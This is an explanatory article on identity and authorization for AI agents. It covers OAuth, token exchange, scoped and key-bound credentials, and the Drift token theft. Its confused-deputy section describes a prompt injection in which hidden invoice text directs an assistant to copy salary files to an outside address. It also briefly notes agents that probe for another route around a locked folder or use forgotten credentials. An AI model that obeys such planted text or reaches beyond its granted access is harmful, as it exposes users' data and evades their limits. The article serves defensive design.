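# Delegated credentials for AI agents and access rules written from plain language

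## How access is granted online, and what changes when an AI agent asks

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or an organisation through tools and online services, such as reading files, sending messages, booking a flight or paying a bill. To decide whether to carry out an agent's request, a service needs to know whose authority the agent is using and how far that authority extends. Delegated credentials and access rules together provide this information. A credential is data that a service accepts as proof of permission, and a delegated credential identifies both the user and the agent acting for the user. Access rules are machine-readable statements of which requests a service should permit. Most users can say in a sentence what they want permitted, but few can write it as a machine-readable rule.

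*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that combines delegated credentials, which extend the web's existing login protocols, with access rules that a language model drafts from the user's own words. In a 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked organisations how they use agents and which risks worry them. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Much of the technology under discussion is older than AI agents, and it is easiest to understand through a single example.

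### Maya and her assistant

Maya works for a company that keeps its documents in an online file service. One folder, projectAlpha, holds a project's plans and correspondence, a subfolder of supplier invoices, and another subfolder, financials2023, with budgets and salary costs. Maya can read and change everything in projectAlpha and in many unrelated folders.

Maya asks an AI assistant to organize the project's files and draft a status report. She tells it that it may read and write in the projectAlpha folders but not in the financial ones. The assistant does most of the job itself, but it asks a second AI system, the invoice agent, to check supplier invoices against orders. The invoices are stored outside financials2023, and Maya did not consider whether an invoice is a "financial" document. Her instruction and the two folder names follow an illustration by South and colleagues.

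### Authentication, authorization, auditability

Authentication confirms who or what is making a request. When Maya types her password and the company's login system checks it, the system authenticates her. Authorization determines what that party may then do. For example, Maya may be allowed to open financials2023 while the assistant is not. People often confuse the two because a human login seems to do both at once. The difference becomes clear with the assistant, which could prove its identity beyond doubt and still lack permission to open the salary files.

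South and colleagues use the third term, auditability, fairly narrowly to mean that all parties can inspect the credentials and the claims in them and verify that nobody has altered them. Security staff usually also want a reliable record of actions. If a salary list turns up outside the company, Maya's employer must be able to find out which program opened the file, under whose authority, and whether anyone has since edited the log.

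### An ordinary OAuth grant

Web applications had to solve a simpler version of Maya's problem long before AI agents. Suppose a person wanted a printing company to fetch their photos from a photo-sharing site. The obvious way was to give the company their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The outside application has to store the password, typically as readable text. It gets far more access than it needs, for as long as the password works. The owner cannot revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes the password and everything it protects.

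OAuth 2.0 replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope (the set of actions and resources that the credential permits) and lifetime. The protocol has four parties. Here, Maya is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, and the file service is the resource server. The authorization server, which is part of her company's login system, checks her consent and issues tokens. The most common form of the exchange runs as follows.

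1. The assistant sends Maya's browser to the authorization server, along with its own client identifier, the scope it wants and an address for the browser to return to.
2. The authorization server authenticates Maya and establishes whether she grants the request. She enters her password here, so the assistant never handles it.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes.
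4. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server, proves its own identity if it is able to keep a secret, and receives an access token. The token never passes through Maya's browser, where other software might pick it up.
5. The assistant presents the access token with each request to the file service, which checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

In step 4 the authorization server may also issue a refresh token. The assistant can later exchange it for new access tokens, of the same or narrower scope, without asking Maya again. An access token may last only an hour, so the refresh token lets a long job continue after she has gone home.

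Maya can approve only the access that a scope can describe. Hardt defines scope as a list of strings, and the authorization server decides which strings exist and what they mean. The server may grant less than the client asked for, but must then tell the client. If the only strings available are "read all files" and "write all files", the token can't include Maya's exception for the financial folders.

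OAuth alone also gives the client no standard way to learn who the user is. OpenID Connect adds one. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a simple identity layer on top of OAuth 2.0. The client can request an ID token together with the access token. The developers' guide *ID Tokens* lists the main contents as the token's lifetime and identifiers for the user, the server that issued the token and the client that requested it. The issuer signs the token with its private key, so the client can detect a forgery. In Maya's case, the ID token gives the assistant information about her. South and colleagues propose further tokens to give the file service information about the assistant, which the ID token was never meant to provide.

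### Roles, attributes and the policy engine

Once a service accepts a token as valid, it checks the request against its own rules, which many organisations arrange by role. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "project member" and then assigns people to it. New staff get the right access on their first day, and an auditor can see who has which permissions. But roles are a coarse way to grant access. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo list broad role-based entitlements among the problems that persist, partly because people collect permissions over the years and seldom lose any. An assistant that takes on Maya's role also gets access to financials2023.

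Attribute-based access control instead tests properties of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A rule might permit a request if the requester is an agent acting for a project member, the file does not have the label "financial", and the project is still open. Such a rule can express Maya's exception, but it depends on someone labelling the files correctly. It would allow access to a budget spreadsheet that had no label.

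The policy engine is the software that applies these rules. It takes a request, such as one from an agent to read a file for a particular user, and compares it with a policy written in a specialised language. It then returns "permit" or "deny", and the file service acts on that decision. The engine is ordinary software with no language model, so the same request under the same policy and circumstances always gets the same result. South and colleagues base much of their argument on this property, because it means that if a policy makes a directory read-only for an agent, the system can enforce that however badly the agent behaves. The engine applies only what the policy contains, even if Maya meant something different.

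### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norman Hardy described a fault in a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It holds authority from one party, takes requests from another, and has no way to determine which authority to use for a given request.

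Prompt injection is text, in material an AI agent reads, that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. It puts the agent in the compiler's position. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, to copy financials2023 to an outside address. The supplier has no access to that folder, but the assistant does if it works with Maya's own credential. If the assistant follows the instruction, the file service receives a valid request.

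The trackr.live blog post *Non-Human Identity for Agentic Systems* argues that prompt injection is a confused-deputy problem "in the classic Hardy sense", not a matter of filtering content. The comparison is sound with respect to authority, but the agent's problem is harder to fix. Hardy's compiler had one field where a user could name a file, and a programmer could add a check there. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one body of text, so any email, web page or PDF could carry an attack. Filters may catch some attacks, but removing the agent's authority works even when they fail. An assistant without access to financials2023 cannot copy it, whatever instructions the invoice contains.

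NIST's guidance is similar. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents the principles that NIST wants such systems to follow. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several of them, including delegation, least privilege (no more access than the job needs), and access decisions that ordinary software makes by fixed rules. Even this combination leaves a gap, because an invoice could also contain an instruction to delete the project plans, which Maya did allow the assistant to change.

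### What the agent changes

Companies have long given programs their own logins, known as service accounts. According to trackr.live, three assumptions make these accounts tolerable: the same code produces the same requests each time, an administrator can fix the permissions once for a known set of operations, and the program's own logic limits the damage it can do. Maya's assistant breaks all three because it chooses each action as it works, partly based on what it has just read, so nobody can list its requests in advance. NIST warned in an August post that an agent with broad access may use tools or data nobody expected, and that even a tightly restricted one may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential. NIST gave no figures for how often this happens. AWS, the cloud provider, adds on its security blog that agents work faster and at a larger scale than people, so any excess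 permission can do more harm.

The user's absence is not an entirely new problem. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline. But a calendar application that syncs at two in the morning repeats what it did the night before, whereas an AI assistant may find a folder locked, look for another route, and have nobody to ask. Sometimes there is no user at all. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a person, within that person's permissions, from agents started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. It is much less obvious whose permissions should limit the second kind.

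Maya agreed to let the assistant in, but she may not know that a second agent, the invoice agent, exists. The OAuth exchange above has one client and one moment of consent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks a way to chain several. They also call it structurally unable to govern agents that create sub-agents without human oversight, and want identity systems for agents designed from first principles. NIST is more conservative and treats OAuth and related standards as the foundation, with extensions now in draft to carry authority along a chain. According to Biometric Update, NIST concedes that current standards do not yet fully meet all its principles. NIST's approach looks right for the step from Maya to the assistant, because the existing protocol already covers most of it, but the disagreement matters from the second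 handover onwards.

### Why a shared password or key is a poor substitute

In practice, many people skip the protocol and give the agent their own password or an API key, which is a long-lived string that a service accepts from any program that presents it. NIST says that people already commonly share personal and company credentials with agents. According to survey figures repeated by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These figures are second-hand and best treated as rough.

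With Maya's password, the assistant can open everything Maya can, including financials2023, her mail and the files of other projects. Her sentence about the financial folders is then only a request to the model, which an injected instruction may override. API keys are often no better. NIST says that they give broad access without finer limits, which is true of the simplest keys, though some services issue restricted ones. Keys also leak into configuration files, notes and logs, and anyone who copies one can use it. Long-lived tokens have the same weakness, and NIST names their loss and misuse as the root cause of many serious incidents.

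Shared credentials also make it hard to tell from a log who acted. Suppose the file service's log shows that "maya" opened the salary list at 02:14. It could have been Maya, the assistant, the invoice agent, or a thief who found the password in a text file. Neither Maya nor her employer can show whether it was her, which is a particular problem in finance and health care, where the law or a contract may require proof of who did what. An agent that runs on Maya's laptop under her own user account causes the same confusion, even if she never gave it a password. Changing a password also locks out every program that used the old one, and replacing a shared key stops every agent that relied on it.

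An OAuth token issued to the assistant solves much of this. The log can show the assistant's client identifier, the scope can be narrower than Maya's own access, and the company can cancel the token without affecting her account. The problems return when the assistant needs help with the invoices and passes its token to an invoice agent. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. The invoice agent can then open every folder the assistant can, although it needs only the invoices and the orders, and the log records all of its actions as the assistant's.

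## Credentials that name both the user and the agent

If an assistant uses Maya's own credential, a log entry showing that "maya" opened the salary list at 02:14 doesn't show whether Maya or the assistant opened it. This is called impersonation, because the request identifies only the user to the file service. Under delegation, the assistant uses a credential that identifies both Maya and the assistant. The log entries for the two cases might look like this:

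| Credential the assistant uses | Entry in the file service's log |
|---|---|
| Maya's password | 02:14, user maya, read financials2023/salaries, permit |
| A token naming Maya and the assistant | 02:14, user maya, agent assistant-7f3, read financials2023/salaries, deny |

Naming the agent in the credential affects the access decision as well as the record. Maya is allowed to open the folder herself, so the service has no basis for refusing a request that names only her. If the request also names the agent, the service can apply a rule that keeps agents out of financial folders.

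An agent can impersonate a user without having her password. An authorization server could issue the assistant a token that names only Maya, and the log would then attribute the assistant's actions to her, even if the token covered only one folder for ten minutes. An agent that clicks through web pages in Maya's logged-in browser also impersonates her. Naming the agent in the token doesn't by itself limit the agent's access, since a token that names both parties may still allow access to every folder Maya has.

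Services today often log an agent's request as the user's own. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, published by the OpenID Foundation (the body behind OpenID Connect), South (2025) argues for replacing this impersonation by having every credential identify both the user and the agent. The software that intercepts requests, such as a gateway in front of the file service, can then record who authorised an action and which agent carried it out. This works even for an old service that accepts only API keys, because the gateway writes both names to its own log and passes the request on with the key the service requires.

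### The three-token proposal

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed one way to build such a credential, in a paper that later appeared in the position-paper track of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The credential is meant to let a service verify that a request comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has given it the necessary permissions. In Maya's case, the procedure would work as follows.

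1. Maya logs in to the OpenID provider, the server that confirms who users are. Here it is her company's login system.
2. She registers the assistant with the provider as her delegate, so that other services can later ask the provider about it. A vendor could do this in the background when it creates the assistant.
3. She issues a delegation token, which authorises the assistant to carry out limited tasks for her.
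4. The assistant presents its credentials to the file service, which verifies them before it allows access.

The file service has three tokens to check:

- **User ID token.** This is the ordinary OpenID Connect ID token, which describes Maya.
- **Agent-ID token.** This describes the assistant. It may contain only a unique identifier, or it may add documentation, capabilities, known limitations and relationships to other AI systems. The agent's owner controls the secret keys that go with it.
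- **Delegation token.** Maya signs this one. It contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, the limits she has set, and conditions such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation. It may also summarise the assistant's goal and give an address for logging what the assistant does.

A reference can be a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a token's contents that changes if the token changes. The delegation token refers to the other two, which don't need to refer back, so the assistant can use one agent-ID token for many users and jobs. A thief who copied Maya's delegation token could not attach it to a different agent, because the hash of that agent's token would not match.

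The descriptive part of the agent-ID token can list an agent's limitations so that a service can account for them. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses through a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever a doctor can. One patient's record includes a specialist's video assessment, which the agent cannot process. It bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

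This design creates two practical problems. In ordinary OAuth the authorization server signs the tokens, but here Maya signs the delegation token herself, so she needs a private key. Few people manage such a key themselves, so her device or employer would probably hold it. ID tokens also expire, often within an hour. If Maya wants the assistant to work overnight, the file service needs a rule for delegation tokens that refer to an expired ID token.

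### The same idea in OAuth Token Exchange

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020, can produce a similar result without a user's signature. It lets a program trade one token for another at the authorization server.

Suppose Maya has signed in to the assistant, which now holds a token that represents her but that the file service does not accept. The assistant sends this "subject token" to the authorization server, along with an "actor token" that proves its own identity, and asks for access to the file service. The server checks both and returns a new access token. Its contents might be:

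```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7f3" },
  "scope": "projectAlpha.read projectAlpha.write",
  "exp": 1791342000
}
```

Each line is a claim, a named piece of information in a token. The first two identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. "sub", short for subject, names the person whose authority the agent is using. "act" names the actor, the party now using that authority. The last line gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the assistant can't change the names or extend the time.

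Another claim, "may_act", goes in the subject token that the assistant submits. In Maya's case it would read "may_act": { "sub": "assistant-7f3" }, meaning that the assistant may become the actor for her. The authorization server can compare this with the actor token. If another program has stolen Maya's subject token and tries to exchange it, the names will not match and the server can refuse. The "may_act" claim records who is eligible to become the actor before the exchange, while "act" records who became the actor. The "scope" value still controls which files the assistant may open.

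RFC 8693 covers both delegation and impersonation. If the server leaves out the "act" claim, the new token names only Maya. A company that wants delegation has to set up its authorization server to include the actor every time. For longer chains, the standard allows nested actor records, which have their own weaknesses.

With Token Exchange, the file service relies on the authorization server to confirm that Maya agreed, whereas the three-token design lets the file service check her signature. This makes little difference inside one company, because the file service already trusts the company's login system to identify Maya and gains little from a second signature that the same system may have made on her behalf.

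### What counts as the same agent

The name "assistant-7f3" could refer to several things. Suppose the assistant's provider switches it from one language model to another at one in the morning, halfway through Maya's job.

If the name refers to the model, the assistant has become a different agent and its credential should stop working. The log would correctly show which model chose each action, but thousands of other assistants may run on the same model, so an investigator could not identify Maya's from the entry. The company also could not cancel her assistant's access without cutting off the others.

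Naming the provider avoids the interruption if the same firm supplies both models. The provider is also the firm Maya's employer is likely to contact after an accident. But the file service still cannot distinguish between assistants from that provider.

A running instance is one copy of the program, from start to stop. It survives a change of model only if the program can switch models without restarting, which some programs can't do. Identifying instances makes logs more precise, because an investigator can tell two copies of the same assistant apart. Instances are less suitable for Maya to approve, because many barely last long enough for her to do so. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article from an association of digital-identity professionals, some agent instances run for hours or days, but most run for only seconds or minutes.

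The last candidate is the workload, an engineering term for software running to do a particular job. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools until the task is finished. Under this definition, the model is something the agent calls, as it might call a database, so replacing the model doesn't change the agent's identity. The work and its log continue without a break. However, Maya may have trusted the assistant because of how the earlier model behaved, and the identifier doesn't show her that the model has changed.

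The three-token proposal can fail in the opposite direction, by blocking the assistant when its model changes. If the agent-ID token lists the model's capabilities, a new model needs a new token. The hash in Maya's delegation token then no longer matches, and the assistant loses access until she signs again. This is safe, but it stops the job while she is asleep. If the delegation token referred to the assistant's permanent identifier instead of hashing the whole agent-ID token, the job would keep running, but the change of model would go undetected.

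It is better to give the workload a fixed identifier and record the model separately, as an attribute that can change. The file service can then apply its own rules about whether a new model affects the assistant's access. For example, the service might let the assistant keep sorting correspondence after a model change but require a new approval before the assistant deletes anything.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) separates an agent's identity from its description. The platform gives each agent a permanent identifier that it never reassigns. Everything else, including the agent's name, goes into separate claims. Services must match the identifier exactly and may not infer permissions from its text. Carleton's reason for the proposal is that, on large platforms, the person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to issue credentials for it, so companies end up sharing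 one credential among all their agents. The draft is exploratory, and Carleton, who works at Anthropic, says that it does not represent the company's position. It covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so a case like Maya's needs another mechanism, such as the "act" claim.

### Agents as ordinary workloads

The workload definition is part of a broader argument that agents need few new standards. Kasselman and five colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, show how to combine existing and emerging protocols into what they call an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), without proposing a new protocol. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September 2026 the IETF listed the original as replaced by a working-group draft named after AIMS. An adopted draft may still change considerably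 before publication.

In the July 2026 revision, every agent has exactly one identifier, written as a web-style address. Its credential ties this identifier to a cryptographic key, so the agent can prove the identifier is its own. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents.

When a credential is due for renewal, the issuing system can check the agent's software and the conditions it is running in, and may refuse to issue a new one. If Maya's assistant had to renew every ten minutes, and the check included the model, her company would detect a change of model within ten minutes. The draft does not require any particular check, so a company that wants this protection has to specify the check.

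To act for Maya, the assistant goes through the usual OAuth exchange. The access token names the assistant in "client_id", the existing claim for the software that requested the token, and Maya in "sub". The file service must consider both when it decides whether to allow a request. It must also keep a tamper-evident record of at least the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. If a check on the agent's condition influenced the decision, the record must include that too, so an investigator could in principle find the change of model in the log.

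The language model must never have access to the credentials. The program around it holds them and makes the requests, so a model that is replaced keeps no token. An instruction in an invoice therefore cannot make the model reveal a token, but it can still lead the model to choose a harmful action.

According to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 3 June, Pieter Kasselman said that AI is software and that engineers are not starting from scratch. He objected to a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols for problems that existing ones address. The response was favourable, but Yaron Sheffer said that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and did not make clear whether the WIMSE methods could stand alone or needed OAuth for critical steps. Justin Richer, a group chair speaking for himself, asked what it looks like when an agent resembles a workload, since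 the draft should avoid cases that do not fit. Carleton wanted specific examples of delegation.

The draft is early, and later versions could address most of these criticisms. Richer's question is harder to resolve. An assistant that a company runs on its own servers clearly fits the definition of a workload. It is less clear what the workload is when Maya installs an assistant on her laptop, the provider runs part of it elsewhere, and the assistant starts several short-lived helpers for one job.

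### New claims, and credentials that the agent carries

South's OpenID Foundation paper accepts workload identity as a starting point. A conventional workload identity identifies the program making a request, but South argues that a service also needs to know an agent's model, version and capabilities, because these affect how the agent is likely to behave. In the near term, South thinks companies will most likely use an enhanced service account whose token has extra fields such as "agent_model", "agent_provider" and "agent_version". An alternative is a sub-identity derived from the user's own session, which would distinguish the assistant from Maya but still depend on her authority.

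OpenID Connect for Agents, one of the proposals that South discusses, would standardise such claims. Without a standard, vendors may each develop their own, and an assistant that uses ten services might need ten descriptions of itself. South reports that the agent-identity products now on sale work together only to a limited extent. A standard would not ensure that the claims are true, because the file service can check who signed the statement that an assistant runs on a certain model, but it usually cannot inspect the model.

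The infrastructure behind workload identity also limits where it can be used. SPIFFE, a widely used system, can issue identities to programs automatically because the organisation running it can see and control the machines. A supplier cannot see the machines on which Maya's assistant runs. To check an order on the supplier's website, the assistant needs something that the supplier can verify from outside.

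Verifiable credentials, a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), suit this case better. An issuer signs a set of statements about a subject, such as a person or an agent, and the holder keeps the credential and presents it when needed. Maya's employer could sign a credential stating that the assistant acts for a member of its purchasing staff. The supplier would check the employer's signature without first sending the assistant through the employer's login system.

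South and colleagues see selective disclosure as an advantage because the holder can reveal only some of the statements. The assistant could show the supplier that it may view orders for the company without revealing Maya's name. The format also avoids having a single identity provider take part in every login, which would reduce privacy. If the statement about the model and the statement about Maya's permission are in separate credentials, the provider can replace the first when the model changes, and the second remains valid.

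OpenID Connect, however, already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, cancelling them and restricting them to one service. A system based only on verifiable credentials would have to reproduce all of that at scale. South and colleagues therefore favour a combination, such as an agent-ID token that contains a verifiable credential. Services that support only ordinary logins could use the token as usual, and those that want more detail could read the credential.

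A verifiable credential would add little for Maya's files, because she, the assistant's token and the file service all belong to one company's system. It becomes more useful as more organisations are involved, especially if they do not already share a login provider.

### Whether existing OAuth is enough

One objection to the new tokens and claims is that OAuth can already name both parties. Brian Campbell, who co-wrote AIMS, told the IETF meeting that OAuth already provides delegated authorization. The standard format for access tokens can identify Maya in "sub" and the assistant in "client_id". If the file service logs both, no new token or claim is needed to show that the assistant was acting for Maya.

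The objection is largely right for this first handover. Many of the failures South describes come from services that record only the user, or from people who share their own passwords with agents. A company can correct both with the standards it already has. South concedes much of this, and considers existing OAuth effective for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present.

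But the answer depends on what "client_id" refers to. If it identifies an application that the whole company uses, the log shows that Maya used the assistant software, but not which assistant or which running copy. The identifier can be even less informative with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, which has relied on a method that lets any program register itself and receive a client identifier. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or an accountable organisation. Having such a client's identifier in the log is of little use after a breach.

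There is also no agreed field for the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put it in "client_id", while South's paper allows "act" or "azp" (authorized party). When an agent acts on its own behalf, Carleton puts it in "sub", where a file service would normally expect a person. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but a service that reads the wrong field could miss the agent or mistake it for a user. Agreement on a common form may therefore matter more than any new type of token.

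Careful configuration cannot fix every case. South finds that OAuth falls short when an agent works across organisations, continues long after the user has left, or serves several people at once. The last case could easily arise in Maya's company. If her whole team instructs the assistant in a shared chat channel, some members may have access to financials2023 and others not, but "sub" can hold only one name. According to South, no popular protocol supports an agent shared in this way.

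## Limiting what a credential allows

The token that names Maya and the assistant also has a scope, "projectAlpha.read projectAlpha.write". Those strings cover everything in the project folder, including financials2023, so the file service keeps the assistant out of the salary list only if it has a separate rule about agents. A credential can carry more of the limit itself, along five dimensions:

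- Action: what the agent may do, such as read, write, delete or pay.
- Resource: which files, accounts or tools it may use.
- Amount: how much it may do, for example a sum of money or a number of messages.
- Time: when the permission ends.
- Intended recipient: which service should accept the credential. A token for the file service should not work at the mail service.

A credential can be narrow in one dimension and very broad in another. A token that lets the assistant only read Maya's files, but covers all of them for a year, would still be valuable to a thief.

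### Maya's grant as a scope string and as a structured request

Many services offer only general scope strings, so the assistant might have to ask for this:

```
scope=files.read files.write
```

An administrator could define more strings, even one for each folder. That works for a few fixed folders, but nobody can prepare a string for every payment amount and every supplier. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an IETF standard with the number RFC 9396, add a parameter that describes the requested access field by field. Maya's grant, modelled on their example for a file service, might look like this:

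```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "https://files.company.example/folder-access",
    "locations": ["https://files.company.example"],
    "permissions": [
      { "path": "/projectAlpha/plans",
        "access": ["read", "write"] },
      { "path": "/projectAlpha/correspondence",
        "access": ["read", "write"] },
      { "path": "/projectAlpha/invoices",
        "access": ["read"] }
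    ]
  }
]
```

The authorization server uses "type" to determine which fields to expect, and "locations" identifies the service that should accept the permission. The time limit stays in the token's expiry claim. The invoices are read-only here because checking them doesn't require changing them, although Maya's sentence didn't make clear whether changes were allowed.

| Request from the assistant | Scope string | Structured request |
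|---|---|---|
| Read a project plan | permit | permit |
| Read the salary list in financials2023 | permit | deny |
| Read a file from another project | permit | deny |
| Change the amount on a supplier's invoice | permit | deny |

If the file service's "write" value includes deleting, the assistant can still delete the project plans under either form. If the service defines a separate "delete" value, the structured request excludes deletion because it doesn't list that value. The structured request also excludes new folders, because it doesn't list them. When someone creates financials2024 next January, the assistant won't have access to it, or to a harmless new folder of meeting notes, until Maya approves a wider grant.

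Whoever writes a request can accidentally ask for too much access, because the standard combines every value in one common field with every value in the others. An object that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. A client that wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects. If Maya's grant used those fields and put everything in one object, the assistant could rewrite invoices.

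Maya also doesn't have to accept the assistant's list as it stands. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a bank customer who chooses, on the consent screen, which accounts an application may see. The authorization server adds those accounts to the grant and returns the updated grant details with the token. Maya could choose folders the same way, which is useful because the assistant may not have the folder names until it has access.

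The structured form suits payments better than any string does. The standard's example authorises a transfer of 123.50 euros to one merchant at one account number. If Maya approved such a payment and a forged invoice then led the assistant to substitute a different account, the bank would refuse the transfer. This check wouldn't help if the forged account number was already in the request Maya approved. Limiting the total across several payments is harder, because a cap of 500 euros per payment allows twenty payments of 500 euros unless the service also keeps a running total.

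These limits work only if the file service enforces them. The authorization server must pass on the approved details, but the file service has to read the paths and apply them to each file request. If an authorization request contains a field that the authorization server doesn't recognise, such as a misspelt restriction, the standard requires the server to reject the request instead of ignoring the field.

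Each service also defines its own types and fields. According to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), the standard gives clients no way to look up what a type requires, so developers have to agree on it separately. Zehavi proposes a way for clients to discover this automatically, which would matter more to an assistant that connects to a new service every day than to an application built for one bank. There is also no standard way to compare two grants. "Write" includes "read" at some services but not at others, so only the service's own definitions can show whether one grant is narrower than another. The same problem arises when the assistant passes work to the invoice agent.

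### Limits on resources and limits on tasks

A list of folders doesn't specify the job Maya wanted done. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits the data and tools an agent may use (e.g. read access to the plans folder), from task scoping, which limits the jobs it may do (e.g. drafting a status report).

They argue that systems should enforce resource scoping and treat any plain-language task limits as a supplement. An administrator can list and group resources, so a policy engine can apply the limits. The same rules work for AI agents and old scripts, and companies already have systems that store, log and compare them. Limits on resources also rule out many tasks indirectly. For example, an assistant without access to salary data can't compare salaries.

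The approach works well for the status report. The assistant needs to read three folders and write one document, so a short list of resources almost fully describes the task.

Suppose instead that Maya asks the assistant to persuade a supplier to deliver two weeks earlier without offering more money. The assistant needs the project correspondence and permission to send email. A rule could let it email only the supplier, at most five times a day, until Friday. However, a polite request and an offer of ten percent more would both use the same tool, address and permission. They differ in their wording, which a list of resources can't capture. Maya could limit the assistant to writing drafts, but then she would have to be available for every round of the negotiation.

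South and colleagues acknowledge that structured rules are less flexible for open-ended tasks. They suggest that an agent could use its knowledge of the environment to try to restate task limits as resource limits, but the negotiation has no task limits suited to this.

Their argument for enforcing resource limits still holds in this example, because they present the limits as a safety net. The assistant may make a foolish offer, but only to one supplier, and it can't attach the salary list. For work of this kind, the resource rule limits the possible damage but doesn't test the agent's judgement.

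### Stolen tokens, and tokens tied to a key

A well-chosen scope doesn't stop a thief from using a bearer token. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares bearer tokens to cash.

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot. Businesses put Drift on their websites and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the incident (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thieves exported large volumes of data from numerous companies between 8 August and at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure is an upper estimate of exposure, not a count of confirmed thefts.

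Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications but, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported, gave no indication that anyone had stolen the tokens. Google issued a public warning on 26 August. Two days later it said the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

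A client alert from the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had been in its development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. The chatbot didn't misbehave, and Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform. Salesloft held working credentials for hundreds of customers, and those credentials also worked from outside Salesloft's systems. The network addresses that Google published for the attack include many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

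The thieves then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. Customers may have pasted these into support requests, for example. Permission to read records can therefore lead to much wider access if the records contain secrets, and the original token's scope would not show this.

Binding a token to a cryptographic key prevents anyone from using a copy of the token without that key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449) defines OAuth's existing method for this.

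1. The program that runs the assistant creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can show to anyone.
2. When it asks the authorization server for an access token, it attaches a short signed statement, called a proof, that contains the public key.
3. The server issues a token tied to that public key.
4. For each request to the file service, the program sends the token with a new proof. This proof contains the web address and method of the request (the method distinguishes fetching a file from deleting it, for instance), the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
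5. The file service checks the signature, compares the key with the one tied to the token, and confirms that the proof matches the request. If anything differs, it refuses.

Someone who copies only the token can't produce a valid proof. If they also copy a proof, they can use it only for the same address and method, and only for the seconds or minutes in which the service accepts it. The service can prevent this reuse too by remembering the proof identifiers it has already seen. Restricting a token to one recipient gives some of the same protection, because a dishonest service couldn't reuse the token elsewhere. However, Fett and colleagues report that many organisations have found this restriction too cumbersome.

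DPoP would probably have made the Drift theft harder, depending on where Salesloft kept the private keys. If they had been in hardware that prevents them from being copied, the thieves would have needed continuing control of Drift's systems to use the tokens. But the thieves could have taken both the keys and the tokens if they were stored together.

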